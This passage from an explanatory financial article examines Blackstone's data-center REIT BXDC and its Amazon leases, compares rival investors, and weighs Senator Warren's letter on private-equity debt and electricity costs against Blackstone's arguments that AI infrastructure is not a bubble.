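
Blackstone's main infrastructure strategy, which owns part of QTS, has returned 18% a year after fees since it started. BXDC's shareholders can expect a first-year yield of about 5% to 6% on the $20 IPO price, plus rent increases and any change in the buildings' value. Amazon gets any profit from developing the 13 data centers.

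The Digital Realty sale also makes Blackstone's reported gains more believable. AI-related investments accounted for nine of the firm's ten largest increases in value in the second quarter. Blackstone estimates many of those values itself because a company like QTS has no market price. A large sale to an experienced buyer is better evidence than an estimate, though Blackstone chose which buildings to sell, and they were in the country's strongest market.

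Selling to other REITs may be a more dependable way for Blackstone's development funds to exit their AI infrastructure investments than new listings. Stenlund reported that two companies linked to Blackstone had recently postponed planned share sales in Asia, and BXDC's own shares had fallen well below $20 by then.

### Rival investors

Other investment firms have made similar investments. In October 2025, a group led by BlackRock agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, which develops and runs data centers in the Americas, for about $40 billion including debt. The group included Microsoft and Nvidia, which both gain directly when more data centers open. A month later, the Canadian investment firm Brookfield launched a program to acquire up to $100 billion of AI infrastructure, starting with a fund that has a $10 billion target. Blue Owl's largest project is the Hyperion campus with Meta.

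| Investor | Largest commitment here | What the amount measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackstone | $185 billion | Value of data centers, finished or not | Spread across development and long-term ownership |
| Brookfield | Up to $100 billion | A plan that includes debt and partners' money | Power, buildings and computing, most of it still to be bought or built |
| BlackRock-led group | About $40 billion | Value of one company | Development, and finding tenants for new sites |
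| Blue Owl | About $27 billion | Cost of developing one campus | Construction, then Meta leaving after a short lease |

The amounts in the table aren't directly comparable. Blackstone's figure includes gains on buildings it has owned for years, while Brookfield's covers what it hopes to buy. Blackstone appears to be well ahead in existing data centers, but the table doesn't show whether it has invested the most money.

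BXDC's investment carries less risk at the start than any of these rivals' because its buildings are finished and leased. Its main risk comes when the leases end.

Investors can also lose heavily on data centers. A letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in June lists a $775 million Brookfield deal, which combined the data center companies Cyxtera and Evoque into one business with 320 megawatts in 50 locations. Cyxtera had gone bankrupt in 2023 with too much debt, even though the AI boom had begun, and its shareholders lost their investment. It rented space to many smaller customers rather than whole buildings to a hyperscaler, so it isn't a close match for BXDC.

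### The Senate letter

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, wrote the letter to Schwarzman on 10 June. She argued that private equity firms, which buy companies using investors' money and debt, were making the problems of data centers worse. She didn't mention BXDC, which had completed its IPO less than a month earlier.

Warren wrote that private equity had supplied about 90% of the value of data center industry deals since 2022 and over 70% of investment in American data centers in 2025. The 2025 figure can't include what hyperscalers spend on their own buildings, because she put private equity's investment that year at $45.7 billion, while the five largest hyperscalers spent an average of about $200 billion a year on data centers from 2021 to 2025. Both her figure and Blackstone's claim to be the largest investor make private investors look more dominant by leaving out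 the companies that build the most.

Her main financial concern is debt. Most of the 451 private equity deals for data center companies from 2022 to 2024 were leveraged buyouts, in which the buyer borrows much of the price and makes the acquired company responsible for the loans. She cited research finding that such buyouts make a company ten times as likely to go bankrupt as similar companies. She argued that if data center companies failed, their lenders could lose money and their customers could lose data or service.

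The bankruptcy figure isn't specific to data centers, and a building with 12 years of rent from Amazon is much safer than a shop chain that has to keep attracting customers. BXDC also isn't buying a company, and its mortgages are limited to the buildings. A default would probably change who collects Amazon's rent without stopping the computers, which Amazon owns. The concern applies more where the tenant is weak or the loan depends on chips, as in some of Blackstone's lending.

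Warren also argued that Blackstone can profit from both sides of the electricity market. It bought the Potomac Energy Center, a power plant in Virginia, while controlling data centers there that could use up to 1,000 megawatts. If data centers push up electricity prices, Blackstone pays more to run them or passes the cost to its tenants, but its power plant earns more. This gives it an advantage over local households, which have no such income to offset higher bills. Owning both the plant and the data centers doesn't show that Blackstone raised prices, since a single plant seldom controls a regional market.

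Electricity bills could rise sharply whoever owns the data centers. Warren cited a study projecting that average American electricity costs would rise by 6% to 29% by 2030, and by up to 57% in places such as Virginia, mainly because of data centers. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects data centers to use about 20% of American electricity in 2035, compared with 5.9% now, according to Stenlund. If a utility builds plants and lines for data centers and the tenants later leave, its other customers could have to pay for them, a risk similar to the one BXDC faces in 2038.

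BXDC exposes the public in another way, because savers can own it through funds without having chosen it. But they can read its accounts every quarter, which they can't do for most private data center companies. Warren asked Blackstone for this kind of information, including the terms of its purchases, who controls each company and how Blackstone changed its finances.

Warren asked for answers by 27 June. On the July call, Schwarzman addressed some of the same complaints without mentioning her. He said Blackstone was working with its data center companies on how they affect workers, the environment and communities, and cited union jobs, training, cooling systems that use no water and new power generation. These measures could help neighbors, but he gave no figures for them and didn't discuss the debt.

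### Blackstone's case against a bubble

Gray argues that the industry won't build too many data centers because they are so hard to build. On the July call, an analyst asked whether high returns would attract so much competition that new investments would earn less. Gray replied that chips, power and planning permission were scarce. Developers also build most large data centers for a tenant who has already signed a long lease. He contrasted this with the "Miami condo effect", in which rising prices lead developers to put up apartments before they have buyers.

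The leases are a real difference, because a developer with a signed lease from Amazon has rent to collect even if the market weakens before the building opens. But leases don't prevent tenants from ordering too much. In the 2000s, buyers put down deposits on many Miami apartments before construction, and some walked away when prices fell. That comparison fits a young computing company whose own customers might disappear better than it fits Amazon, which has the money and the obligation to keep paying.

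If Amazon did order too much, its long leases would only delay the problem for BXDC. Gray said he expected the shortage of computing to continue "at least in the near term". He may be right, but that forecast is of little use to BXDC's shareholders in judging what will happen in 2038.

Schwarzman was more cautious than Gray. He said Blackstone was mindful of "excessive exuberance" and had chosen its investments carefully, many of them with some protection against losses. BXDC has some protection during its first leases, but it depends on one purchase, while Blackstone has hundreds of other investments.

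Gray also listed "community pushback" among the reasons computing power is scarce, so critics who block new projects may raise the value of existing data centers like BXDC's.

Blackstone has sites for about 23 times the capacity of BXDC's two Amazon campuses, and it said in July that its data center business could double in the next few years. If that expansion succeeds, its other funds may own some of the newer buildings competing with BXDC's for Amazon's business in 2038.
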